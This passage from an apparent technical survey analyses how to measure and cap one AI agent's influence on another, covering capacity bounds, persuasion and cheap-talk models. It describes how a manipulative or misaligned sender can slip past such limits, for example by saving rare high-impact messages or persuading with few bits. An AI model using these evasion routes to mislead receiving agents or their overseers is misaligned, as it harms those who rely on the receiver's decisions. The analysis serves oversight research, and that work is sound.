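| 8 | 0.541 | 0.597 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

(The CIC figures are in nats. The published values start from a minimum equal to the natural logarithm of the number of messages, such as 1.386 for four messages, where mutual information would start from zero. The table subtracts that minimum. "Almost no influence" means a published value within 2% of it.)

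The signals arose because each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the action the agent was about to take, so even an output layer with random weights would tend to produce different messages before different actions. When Lowe and colleagues left the message output untrained, speaker consistency stayed high, at 0.171, 0.428 and 0.686 for the three sizes. When they gave messages a separate network, it fell to 0.028, 0.124 and 0.020.

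The receiver had little reason to listen, because the payoff tables already revealed most of what the messages contained. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict an agent's action, and these were almost as accurate without the agent's message as with it. If every weight on the message input were zero, the receiver could not be listening, but in this experiment those weights were about as large as the ones on the payoffs, so inspecting them would not have shown whether it was.

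Lowe and colleagues don't suggest that this failure is frequent, although sharing layers between outputs is common. Because it can happen, a readable and consistent message log is weak evidence that the messages influence any agent's behavior.

### Influence that cancels out across situations

An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, was meant to detect whether an agent listens to another's messages. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, calculated over all games together. Lowe and colleagues show that it can miss a receiver that pays close attention. Suppose a sender truthfully announces its next action and the receiver always picks the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "I will take action 1" is action 1 in some games and action 2 in others. Over many games, both replies follow each announcement equally often,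 so the score is zero. The payoff table has the same role here as the valve's starting position.

CIC avoids this by calculating the mutual information within each game before averaging. If the sender is equally likely to announce either action, and the receiver's best reply depends on the announcement, the game contributes one bit. But if a game's payoffs make the sender's announcement certain, CIC gives zero for that game too, because it weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that game.

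### Which messages to compare

The honest tester from the software example shows how much this weighting matters. Suppose the current change is sound, so the tester is certain to send "sound", and the deploying agent ships if and only if it reads that word. The deploying agent depends on the message completely, but the score ranges from nothing to the maximum:

| Source of the alternative messages | Chance of "sound" | Influence in bits |
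|---|---|---|
| The tester's policy for this change | 1 | 0 |
| The tester's messages over all changes | 0.3 | 0.881 |
| Both messages equally likely | 0.5 | 1 |

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) point out in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* that mutual information can be close to zero even when the sender fully controls the receiver. In their example, the sender almost always says the same thing and the receiver repeats whatever it hears. Their own measure, message effect, uses the single-message KL formula but draws the alternative messages uniformly. It counts changes in the receiver's next message as well as in its choice.

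The measure was tested on a game in which one agent sees a fruit, the other sees two tools, and the pair must pick the better tool. For agents without memory, the fruit agent's effect on the tool agent was 0.13 when messages were blocked and 5.0 when they were allowed. The tool agent's effect on the fruit agent rose from 0.05 to 3.9, and the share of correct choices rose from 84.8% to 96.9%. The fruit agent probably had more influence because the tool agent made most of the final choices and needed to know about the fruit.

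When messages are sentences, alternatives drawn uniformly at random are mostly strings of words that make no sense in the conversation. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) therefore recommends drawing alternatives from the sender's own policy in the same state, so that they fit what came before. It also advises against using just one alternative, because that one may mean the same as the original message, and the score would then be zero even for an attentive receiver.

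Which choice is better depends on what an auditor wants to know. Drawing alternative messages from the sender's own policy shows how much its choice of words matters given how it behaves now. This reveals little about what would happen if a reliably honest sender stopped being honest, because nearly all of the alternatives would be honest too. To assess that risk, the auditor has to include messages the sender would not currently write, such as the opposite report. If the auditor only wants to know whether influence exists, the exact probabilities don't matter as long as every message has some chance of being chosen. Seitzer and colleagues prove for an agent's actions that if one set of probabilities reveals an influence in a given situation, every set that gives each action some chance will reveal it too. The same reasoning applies to messages.

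Comparing a message with silence can also make a useless message look useful. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a receiver may fail when its message input goes blank, even if the messages never contained anything useful. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) separates the effect of receiving any message from the effect of receiving a particular one. Its audit gives the receiving language model the real message, a message the same sender wrote about another example, a message the receiver generated itself, or no message. The self-generated message helps show whether a second agent adds anything beyond the extra computation.

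### What to hold fixed, and for how long

A comparison between messages is fair only if everything before the message stays the same, including the agent's memory if it has one. Otherwise an earlier event could affect both the message and the action, as a shared instruction can. For language models, this means keeping the task and the previous conversation unchanged. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) does this when it reruns a receiver with a different message and compares the probabilities of its answers.

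An experimenter can vary a message's content and its supposed author separately. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays each decision with seven prompts that differ only in the latest block of text. One prompt presents the partner's words as something the receiver said earlier, and another attributes fixed filler text to the partner. Comparing the replies helps to separate the effects of content and authorship.

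Variables that come after the message need different treatment, because holding them fixed can remove part of the influence. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a source sends one bit directly to its destination and another through an intermediary. If the experimenter also sets what the intermediary passes on, the measure counts only the first bit. That is correct for measuring direct influence, but it would be misleading for a sender that works through other agents, because the score would omit its indirect influence.

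CIC and the formula of Jaques and colleagues measure influence only on the receiver's next action, so they can miss a message that changes a plan several steps later, or a set of messages that has an effect only when the receiver combines them. The computation grows quickly when the calculation is extended to more steps, because ten possible messages per step give 100,000 sequences over five steps. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the sender's policy and following nearby agents for a limited time, but left this for later work.

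### Influence a sender has and influence it could have

All of these scores depend on how often the sender uses each message, except where the experimenter chooses the proportions. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all possible proportions:

C = max over p(m) of I(M; A)

At the junction, the search robot's maximum influence, or capacity, is 0.531 bits, which it reaches by sending "left" and "right" equally often. Its actual influence was 0.358 bits, so it could exert about 50% more by changing what it sends. The honest tester's actual influence within a single change is zero, but its capacity is 1 bit.

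Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as factual influence and channel capacity as potential influence. They prefer mutual information for analysing data, because capacity depends on the effects of messages that rarely or never occur, and a log contains little evidence about those effects. This objection is weaker when an experimenter can test the receiver with any message. Worst-case guarantees use capacity because, in a given situation, it depends only on how the receiver responds, so a sender cannot lower it by behaving well during an audit.

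Research on single agents uses a closely related idea called empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that this is potential influence, because the distribution of actions that achieves this capacity is generally not the one the agent follows. The original definition fixes a sequence of actions in advance and considers only the final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead maximises directed information over all the states along the way, so that each action can depend on what has happened so far.

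*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows how far an agent's potential influence can exceed the influence measured when it picks actions uniformly. In its example, 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent picks uniformly, the mutual information between action and effect is only about 0.05 nats. The capacity, which is the highest mutual information the agent could achieve, is 0.69 nats (1 bit), because it could use the exceptional action half the time. If the 100 actions were messages and one of them made a receiver abandon its task, a test that sampled messages uniformly would give the sender a score close to zero, even though the sender had complete control over whether the receiver abandoned the task.

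Capacity is harder to define for a whole team. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. What one sender could achieve depends on what the others send at the same time, so an auditor has to decide whether to treat their messages as fixed, random or part of a joint effort.

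## What a limit on influence guarantees

A designer who can measure a sender's influence can also try to keep it below a limit. Influence scores don't depend on the sender's motive, so the same limit applies to honest and misaligned senders. A limit on mutual information gives weak protection because rare messages can still have drastic effects. A limit on capacity covers every message the sender could write and implies a definite limit on harm, but it restricts helpful messages as much as harmful ones.

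### Limits on average influence

Suppose a receiver takes a harmful action 1% of the time after most messages, but one particular message makes it certain to take that action. If the sender uses that message once in 1,000 times, the overall probability of the harmful action is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01099. The mutual information between message and action is:

0.001 × log₂(1/0.01099) + 0.999 × D(0.01‖0.01099) = 0.0065 + 0.0001 = 0.0066 bits

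The rare message scores 6.5 bits by itself, but mutual information multiplies that score by how often the sender uses the message. A sender that uses two messages equally often, one making an action 55% likely and the other 45%, scores slightly more (0.0072 bits), even though neither message has much effect. Any limit on mutual information that stops the sender of the rare message therefore also stops this one.

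An average limit protects against some kinds of harm. In 1,000 rounds, the receiver takes the harmful action about 11 times instead of 10. The extra action matters little if it is a minor mistake but a great deal if it is a disaster. The score can also fall as the danger grows, and it would be zero if the sender always sent the harmful message.

Researchers studying leaks of secret data have the same problem. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example in which one program reveals a whole secret key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while another always reveals the first few bits. For an 80-bit key, the first program leaks 10.2 bits of mutual information and the second leaks 11. But an attacker has at least a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the key from the first program's output, compared with about 1 in 6 × 10²⁰ from the second's.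 *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) contrasts privacy methods that cap mutual information with differential privacy, which limits how much changing any single record can alter the probability of any output. A cap on mutual information alone still allows a secret to be fully disclosed, provided this happens rarely enough.

### One reference point for every message

Capacity does reflect the dangerous message. For the receiver above, capacity is 0.96 bits, almost 150 times the mutual information, because it accounts for the possibility that a sender uses the dangerous message about half the time.

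To see what a limit on capacity implies, write Pₘ for the receiver's action probabilities after message m, and let Q be any probability distribution over the same actions. Mutual information equals the smallest average divergence from a single Q, and the Q that achieves it is the receiver's average behaviour. Capacity is the largest value this can take over all the sender's possible habits:

C = max over p(m) of [ min over Q of Σ p(m) D(Pₘ‖Q) ]

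The redundancy-capacity theorem allows the maximum and minimum to swap places:

C = min over Q of [ max over m of D(Pₘ‖Q) ]

So if the capacity is at most C, there is one reference distribution Q that lies within a KL divergence of C from the receiver's behaviour after every message. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, credit the classical result to Gallager and Ryabko and prove a more general version for any finite set of outcomes. They describe capacity as the radius of a family of distributions, with Q at its centre. ("Redundancy" comes from data compression, where D(Pₘ‖Q) is the space an engineer wastes by using a code designed for Q.)

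The theorem can also be understood by contradiction. Suppose the sender already uses its messages in the proportions that reach capacity, and Q is the receiver's resulting average behaviour. If some message moved the receiver's behaviour further than C from Q, the sender could raise the mutual information by using that message slightly more often, which is impossible because the mutual information is already at its maximum. At the search robot's junction, where the partner follows either message nine times in ten, Q is an even choice between left and right. Each message moves the partner's behaviour 0.531 bits from Q, which equals the capacity.

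The guarantee requires the limit to hold separately in every situation the receiver can face, because influence that averages to zero across situations can still be complete in each one, as it was for the valve. The guarantee also covers only the receiver as it was when the designer established the limit, so further learning can invalidate it. Finally, the maximum must be taken over every message the receiver could read. Testing a sample of messages can't establish that maximum, because the sample may miss a message with unusually large influence. A designer therefore needs a mathematical argument about how the receiver works, or a mechanism that enforces the limit.

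### From divergence to harm

The next step turns divergence into a difference in probability. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

total variation(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2)

Here the divergence is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With a capacity of 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is √0.01 = 0.1, so no message can move any action's probability more than 0.1 from its value under the reference.

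A limit on influence also limits how much a message can change the receiver's expected payoff. The expected payoffs under two distributions differ by at most the total variation between the distributions times the range between the best and worst payoffs. If total variation is limited to 0.1 and the receiver's payoffs run from 0 to 100, no message can move its expected payoff by more than 10 from the reference, whatever the sender wants and whether or not the message is true.

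This limit is not much higher than the shift a sender can achieve. If one of two messages makes a receiver 60% likely to take an action and the other makes it 40% likely, the capacity is 0.0201 nats, and each message shifts the probability by 0.1 from even odds. At the junction, the capacity of 0.368 nats gives a limit of 0.43, while the true shift is 0.4.

However, the reference distribution is a mathematical midpoint and may not match how the receiver behaves after an honest message. An honest message could move the receiver 0.1 from the reference in one direction, and a misleading message could move it 0.1 in the other. Manipulation means harm compared with an honest message, so the relevant guarantee at 0.02 nats limits that harm to a fifth of the payoff range, twice the limit measured from the reference.

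*Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) avoids the midpoint by comparing a model's action probabilities with and without an attack. It shows that the KL divergence between them is at most (L²/4κ²) times the squared distance between the attacked and unattacked versions of what the model conditions on. L limits how sharply the model's scores for actions can respond to a change in what it conditions on, and κ is a temperature. Raising the temperature makes the model's choices more random. By Pinsker's inequality, doubling it halves the guaranteed limit on the shift in probabilities, but it does this by making the model less responsive to all differences between inputs, including useful ones.

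The guarantee depends on the range of payoffs as well as the capacity C. To keep the expected payoff within L of the reference when payoffs span a range R, this argument requires C ≤ 2(L/R)². If L is a tenth of R, the limit is 0.02 nats. If the worst action costs $1 million and the designer can accept an expected loss of $1,000, the limit falls to two millionths of a nat. A uniform limit strict enough for the worst action would stop nearly all communication about harmless actions, which is a reason to weight penalties by the damage an action could do.

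### What honest senders lose

The downside is easiest to see in the software example if half of all changes are sound, so the deploying agent is right half the time without any messages.

If the capacity from messages to actions is at most 0.02 nats, the probability of shipping can differ by at most 0.2 between the messages "sound" and "faulty". An honest tester can then raise the agent's accuracy from 0.5 to at most 0.6, and an inverted tester can lower it to no less than 0.4. The limit C applies only to how the agent responds to messages, so choosing it sets both bounds.

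Average accuracy alone would rarely justify such a limit. In this example, following every message gives higher accuracy than the limited response unless the inverted tester writes more than half of them. A designer who knew the inverted tester's share of messages would do best to have the agent follow the messages either fully or not at all. The limit protects a designer who doesn't know that share, but it gives up most of what an honest tester could have contributed.

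### Many rounds

The protection also wears out. Van Erven and Harremoës show that divergences add up over independent rounds. When later rounds depend on earlier ones, the sum of the limits for each round is still an upper limit on the total. After n rounds with a capacity of C nats each, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of an event to shift from the reference by:

√(nC/2), up to a maximum of 1

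With a limit of 0.02 nats per round, the probability of any event can change by at most 0.1 after one round, 0.5 after 25 rounds and 1 after 100. From then on the limit guarantees nothing, because a change of 1 allows an event to go from impossible to certain.

If a single harmful action is enough to cause a disaster, a limit that looks strict for one message can provide almost no protection over many. Consider a receiver that never takes a harmful action after an honest message but takes it 5% of the time after a misleading one. Its capacity is 0.019 nats, which is within the limit. If the sender misleads it in 100 rounds, and the receiver responds independently each time, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

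Harm that accumulates gradually is a less extreme case. If each round presents the receiver with a fresh situation, the limit of a tenth of the payoff range applies to every round, and so to the average. But an early message can also put the receiver in a worse position later. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this effect in training language models on long texts. If each step adds at most δ nats of divergence, the probabilities of the contexts the model has reached by step t may have shifted by up to √((t − 1)δ/2). One resulting worst-case bound grows as the number of steps to the power 1.5, because later steps begin from contexts that have already shifted.

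A designer can make the guarantee last longer by lowering the limit for each round, but honest senders pay for it:

| Capacity per round (nats) | Largest shift from the reference in one round | Accuracy with an honest tester, at most | Accuracy with an inverted tester, at least | Rounds until the guarantee is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 100 |
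| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 10,000 |

Keeping the total shift over 100 rounds within 0.1 requires a capacity of 0.0002 nats per round. At that level, an honest tester can improve the deploying agent's accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Short messages and small responses

Limiting the number of bits in a message gives much weaker protection than limiting the receiver's response. One bit is enough to encode "ship" or "hold", and the receiver may obey it every time. The capacity is then a full bit, or 0.693 nats, about 35 times the limit used above. Conversely, a receiver may read a 10,000-word report and change its action probabilities by less than 1%.

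A limit on the message also limits the response, because nothing the receiver does with a message can add information that the message didn't carry. Van Erven and Harremoës give the general form of this rule, the data-processing inequality: processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them. But to reach 0.02 nats this way, a designer needs messages that carry far less than one bit. One method is to add noise. A channel that flips a one-bit message 40% of the time has a capacity of 0.0201 nats, however the receiver responds.

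Another method is to allow messages less often, but this again limits only the average influence. A sender allowed one bit every 50 rounds averages only 0.02 bits a round, yet it can completely determine the receiver's action in the round when the message arrives. A sender that adapts to the cap can save its message for the round that matters most.

Software security has a measure of influence that depends only on the response. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) describes a definition by Newsome and colleagues, in which an attacker's quantitative influence on a variable is the logarithm of the number of values the variable can take. If an attacker's input can set a variable to any of 256 values, the influence is 8 bits, whether the input is one line long or a whole file. But every value counts equally, so a variable with two possible values scores 1 bit even if one of them gives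 the attacker full control of the computer.

### What an observer can gain, and what a receiver can lose

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, has a theorem that connects capacity with payoffs. The theorem concerns a different channel, from what the sender knows to the message it writes. An observer reads the message and chooses a guess or an action. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) represents the observer's goal as a gain function g(a, x), which is the benefit of choosing a when the truth is x. The gain might come from guessing a whole password, part of it, or a value close to it. The leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the message raises the observer's best expected gain.

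A designer may not know what the observer wants or already believes. The theorem covers every case at once, provided gains are never negative:

expected gain with the message ≤ expected gain without it × Σₘ maxₓ p(m | x)

Min-capacity is the logarithm of the sum, over all messages, of each message's highest probability under any truth. The observer's gain from a message m is a sum over possible truths x, with each term weighted by p(m | x). Replacing every weight with the highest one can only increase this sum, which then equals that highest weight times the gain the observer could have had without the message. So if these highest probabilities add up to 1.02 across all messages, no observer can improve its expected gain by more than 2%, whatever its goal.

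Min-capacity is at least as large as Shannon's capacity, and Issa and colleagues show that limiting Shannon's capacity does not give the same protection. They arrive at min-capacity, which they call maximal leakage, by asking how much a message can help an attacker guess any feature of a secret. Even this stricter measure averages over messages, and *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) points out that it can be low even when a single message reveals the secret completely.

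The theorem limits what an observer can gain from messages, not what a receiver can lose to a misaligned sender. The observer in the theorem knows how the sender chooses its messages and always picks the best response, so a message can never leave it worse off than silence. A fixed receiver may misunderstand the messages. In the original example, 30% of changes are sound. If a tester says "sound" about every change, its messages carry no information about the changes, so the min-capacity is zero. An observer who knew this would ignore the messages, hold every change and be right 70% of the time. A deploying agent trained on the honest tester would ship every change and be right only 30% of the time.

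The theorem also doesn't help when the receiver reads messages correctly. With the persuasive tester, the deploying agent is exactly as accurate as it would be with no messages, so the gain factor is 1 and the leakage for this agent's goal is zero. The agent still does worse than it would with an honest tester. Lowering the limit on information would make such losses harder to avoid, because an honest tester would also have to reveal less.

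Measuring a gain as a factor can also misrepresent its size. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider a database of 1,000 random ten-bit passwords and a program that reveals one of them. The probability of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The probability of guessing the password of at least one user, chosen by the guesser, rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, so both increases count as 10 bits. They recommend using the difference when gains represent money. Differences also allow for negative payoffs, unlike ratios.

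The same formula does limit harm if a designer applies it to the channel from messages to actions. Van Erven and Harremoës show that there is then a reference distribution over actions such that no message can raise any action's probability above its reference value by more than the given factor. If losses are never negative, the expected loss can't exceed its reference value by more than that factor either. This is useful when the harmful action is very unlikely under the reference, because a small factor keeps it very unlikely. However, this limit restricts helpful messages more than an ordinary limit on capacity does. With two possible actions and a limit of 0.02 nats, the probability of either action can differ by only about 0.02 between any two messages, so an honest tester in the even-odds example could raise the agent's accuracy only from 0.50 to about 0.51.

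A correct limit on what messages reveal does not by itself limit the damage they can do. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues more generally that a bound on information need not bound harm when the agents are strategic.

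## Strategic senders and limited channels

The guarantees in the previous section hold whatever the sender's goals are. Economic models give more specific predictions because they assume that the sender chooses its messages to serve its own goals and that the receiver knows this. In cheap talk, the sender sees the facts and then writes whatever suits it. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender first commits to a rule for turning facts into messages, and the receiver knows the rule. Both models assume that the receiver draws the correct conclusion from each message, so neither covers the fixed receivers that an inverted tester can mislead.

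Persuading can take fewer bits than informing, so a cap on bits may restrict an honest sender without restricting one that aims to persuade. Some restrictions make a self-interested sender more useful, but they work by changing which facts it can report, and the number of bits allowed is a poor guide to whether a restriction will help.

### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a conflict of interest limits communication even when the channel has unlimited capacity. Suppose a planning agent knows what share of a computer cluster a job needs, and a scheduling agent decides how much to allot. The share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The scheduler wants to allot exactly that share, but the planner, which sends the message, always wants a little more. The extra amount, b, is the sender's bias. Each agent's loss is the square of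 the difference between the allotment and the amount it wants.

Exact reports can't last in this situation. If the scheduler believed them, the planner would add b to each one. A scheduler that expected this would subtract b, and the planner would then have a reason to add more. Vaguer reports, which give only the interval containing the true share, can last. The planner no longer gains by exaggerating slightly, because claiming the next interval up would usually raise the allotment by too much.

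One condition determines the intervals. A planner whose true share lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal allotment has to be halfway between the scheduler's two responses. The scheduler responds to each message with the midpoint of the interval, and it follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If N intervals cover the range from 0 to 1, the shortest has length:

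(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

This length is positive only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the planner has at most three distinguishable messages:

| True share | Scheduler's response |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

At the first boundary, the planner's ideal is 0.183, halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. The messages carry 1.40 bits and reduce the scheduler's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. With a bias of 1/4, the expression for two intervals is exactly 1, so the planner can't convey anything.

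*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the theory of cheap talk to agents that learn to communicate. If the agents' rewards conflict, giving them a wider channel does not make their messages more precise, because more precise messages would not be an equilibrium. The paper recommends bringing the rewards closer together, making messages reduce the sender's reward, or letting one agent commit to a strategy. Cheap talk also always has an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, so a training run that ends with an unused channel may have converged correctly.

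### Noise can help both sides

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that a little random error in the channel improves welfare for almost every level of bias, b. In the planner's case both agents gain, because their expected losses differ by a constant, b².

With a bias of 1/4, the planner can convey information only if the channel is noisy. Suppose the planner can say "high" or "low", and one "high" in ten arrives as "low". Because a "low" may be a corrupted "high", the scheduler allots more after "low" than it would if messages always arrived intact. A planner that wants larger allotments is therefore willing to say "low" when the true share is small. In equilibrium, it says "low" when the share is below 1/6, and the scheduler allots 0.25 after "low" and 0.583 after "high". At 1/6, the planner wants 0.417, which is halfway between the two allotments, so it is indifferent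 between the messages. The scheduler's mean squared error is 0.0625, down from 0.083 with a perfect channel.

Without the noise, the scheduler would respond to the same "low" with 0.083, and a planner just below the boundary would say "high" instead. An error rate of 10% is better here than 5% or 20%. Blume and colleagues prove that some level of noise achieves the best payoff any communication device could provide. The working paper, *Noisy Talk* (2007), adds that any amount of noise can help for a range of biases. The receiver has to know about the noise, and the sender must be unable to remove it, for example by repeating the message until it gets through.

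### Language models as senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the planner's role in an abstract version of the game. Each model saw the true number, the bias and the payoff rule, then wrote one message. As the bias rises from 0.01 to 0.12, the number of messages in the most informative equilibrium falls from seven to two.

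The models simply stated the true number plus their bias. On a scale where full disclosure scores 1, their messages averaged 0.96 at the smallest bias and 0.82 at the largest, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 for the best equilibrium. These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling a textbook formula. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the true intervals instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

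This is weak evidence of honesty, because the truth also served the sender best. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted the receiver to the models' actual messages, so it learned to subtract the bias. Against such a receiver, a fully revealing sender loses b², and a sender that reports intervals loses more. They say the experiment can't show what the models would do where vagueness serves the sender better. The result also depends on the receiver having learned, since one that took each number literally would choose the true value plus b, which is what the sender wants.

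### Committing to a rule

The persuasive tester from the software example belongs to the second model, Bayesian persuasion. The deploying agent initially believes that a change is sound with probability 0.3. Its beliefs after the tester's messages must also average 0.3, because a message can't alter how many changes are sound. The tester's best rule follows from this constraint.

The agent ships only when it thinks soundness at least 50% likely. If it ships a share λ of all changes, those changes contribute at least 0.5λ to the average belief, so 0.5λ ≤ 0.3 and λ can't exceed 0.6. To reach 0.6, the message "sound" must leave a belief of exactly 0.5, and "faulty" must leave a belief of 0. The second condition means that the tester says "sound" about every sound change. If it also says "sound" about a share x of faulty ones, the first condition is:

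0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) = 0.5

The solution is x = 3/7, as in the original example. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method uses a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. Straight lines join points on the graph, and the height of the highest line at the starting belief is the sender's best expected payoff. For the tester, that line runs from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 0.5, so its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

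Agents can find such rules by trial and error. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) trained a professor agent that recommends students and a recruiter agent that wants to hire only strong ones. A third of the students were strong. In theory, the professor should recommend all of the strong students and half of the weak ones, which gets two thirds of all students hired. The trained professor settled on recommending all of the strong students and 45% of the weak ones, or on the same rule with the meanings of the two letters swapped. The recruiter could see which rule the professor had chosen, so it could read swapped letters correctly. The professor earned 0.54 on average, compared with 0.67 in theory, and the recruiter earned 0.06, compared with 0.33 under honest letters.

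Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent outside such an experiment commits to anything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer to model AI advisers as cheap talk, because the advisers write after seeing the facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that anyone has verified. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that persuasion fits better, because training shapes the policy that produces the messages. Fixed weights do settle a sender's rule before any case comes up, but persuasion also requires the receiver to know the rule. In practice, the receiver needs a long record of messages and outcomes from a sender that hasn't changed since. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) describes an intermediate model, in which the sender may depart from its announced rule and the receiver detects this with some probability.

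### A cap on what messages reveal

The honest tester removes all 0.881 bits of the deploying agent's uncertainty about each change. The persuasive tester conveys only 0.281 bits, because a report of "sound" leaves the agent at even odds on whether the change is sound. A cap of 0.3 bits per change would therefore block full honesty but not the persuasive strategy. Le Treust and Tomala (2018), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Strategic Communication*, point out that optimal persuasion requires a fixed amount of information, and that a sender with more capacity does best to leave the excess unused.

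A stricter cap does affect the persuasive tester. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, calculate how much. In their model, the sender faces n independent copies of the same problem and can use a channel of capacity C a total of k times. Its best average payoff is at most V(μ, kC/n), where:

V(μ, c) = max Σ λₘ u(νₘ), subject to Σ λₘ νₘ = μ and H(μ) − Σ λₘ H(νₘ) ≤ c

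Here μ is the receiver's starting belief, λₘ is how often message m arrives, νₘ is the receiver's belief after reading it, and u(νₘ) is the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on that belief. The first constraint is the averaging rule from the previous derivation. The second limits the messages to at most c bits of information about the facts. The formula is an upper limit because no rule can send more information through a channel than its capacity.

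As the number of copies grows, the sender's best payoff approaches this limit. Many copies are necessary because codes that make full use of a noisy channel work only on long sequences. The receiver here forms its own beliefs and acts on them, whereas coding theory usually assumes a receiver that accepts the decoded message. Most of the proof shows that the receiver's beliefs end up close to the intended ones in nearly every copy.

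Le Treust and Tomala give an example of a firm that wants investors to approve its projects, half of which are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With unlimited messages, the firm can get 4/7 of its projects approved (57%). It gets fewer approved if it may send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If it ignores half of the projects, it gets 2/7 of the total approved (29%). If it groups the projects in pairs and sends one message about each pair, it gets 1/3 approved (33%). With very large groups, the share approaches 52%, so halving the number of messages reduces approvals only slightly.

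### The tester under a cap of 0.1 bits

With a cap of 0.1 bits per change, the messages must leave at least 0.781 bits of uncertainty on average. The persuasive tester still wants "sound" to leave a belief of exactly 0.5, since anything more convincing would use up information without getting more changes shipped. If q is the belief after "faulty", the two constraints are:

0.5λ + (1 − λ)q = 0.3

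λ + (1 − λ)H(q) = 0.781

The solution is λ = 0.42 and q = 0.155, so the tester still gets about 42% of changes shipped. It can do this by calling about 70% of sound changes and 30% of faulty ones "sound".

For the honest tester, the aim is to make the receiver right as often as possible. The best messages under a cap leave the receiver with the same chance of error, D, after either message, and H(D) must equal 0.781. This gives D = 0.232, so the receiver is right about 77% of the time. The same calculations for other caps give:

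| Cap per change (bits) | Shipped with the persuasive tester | Receiver right with the persuasive tester | Receiver right with the honest tester, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 70% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 70% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 70% | 71% |

With a cap of 0.1 bits, the persuasive tester keeps 70% of its effect on shipping, while the honest tester keeps less than a quarter of the accuracy it adds over sending no message. Lowering the cap to 0.01 bits nearly stops the persuasion but also makes the honest tester hardly useful.

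With the persuasive tester, the deploying agent is right 70% of the time under every cap, so the cap changes which mistakes it makes but not how many. With no cap, the agent never holds a sound change, but 30% of all changes are faulty ones that it ships. With a cap of 0.1 bits, it ships faulty changes 21% of the time and holds sound ones 9% of the time. This is better for someone who cares mainly about keeping faulty software from users.

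These figures apply to a tester that handles many changes together. If it instead sends one single-bit message per change through a channel that flips the bit 31.6% of the time, the capacity is still 0.1 bits, but even an honest tester's "sound" raises the deploying agent's belief only to 0.48. The agent therefore holds every change, and neither tester has any effect. A designer who tested the cap on one change at a time would conclude that it stops persuasion completely. Le Treust and Tomala also extend the theorem to a mixture of different problems. The capacity then limits the total information sent across all of them, so a sender can use most of its bits on the decisions it cares about.

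A cap has the same effect as charging the sender for each bit, with the charge depending on how much the sender would gain from more capacity. The charge is zero when the cap exceeds what the sender needs. Setting the same charge for every sender can again restrict the honest tester more. Suppose the persuasive tester earns 1 for each shipped change, the honest tester earns 1 for each correct decision, and both are charged 1 per bit. The honest tester does best by staying silent, while the persuasive one still gets about 54% of changes shipped.

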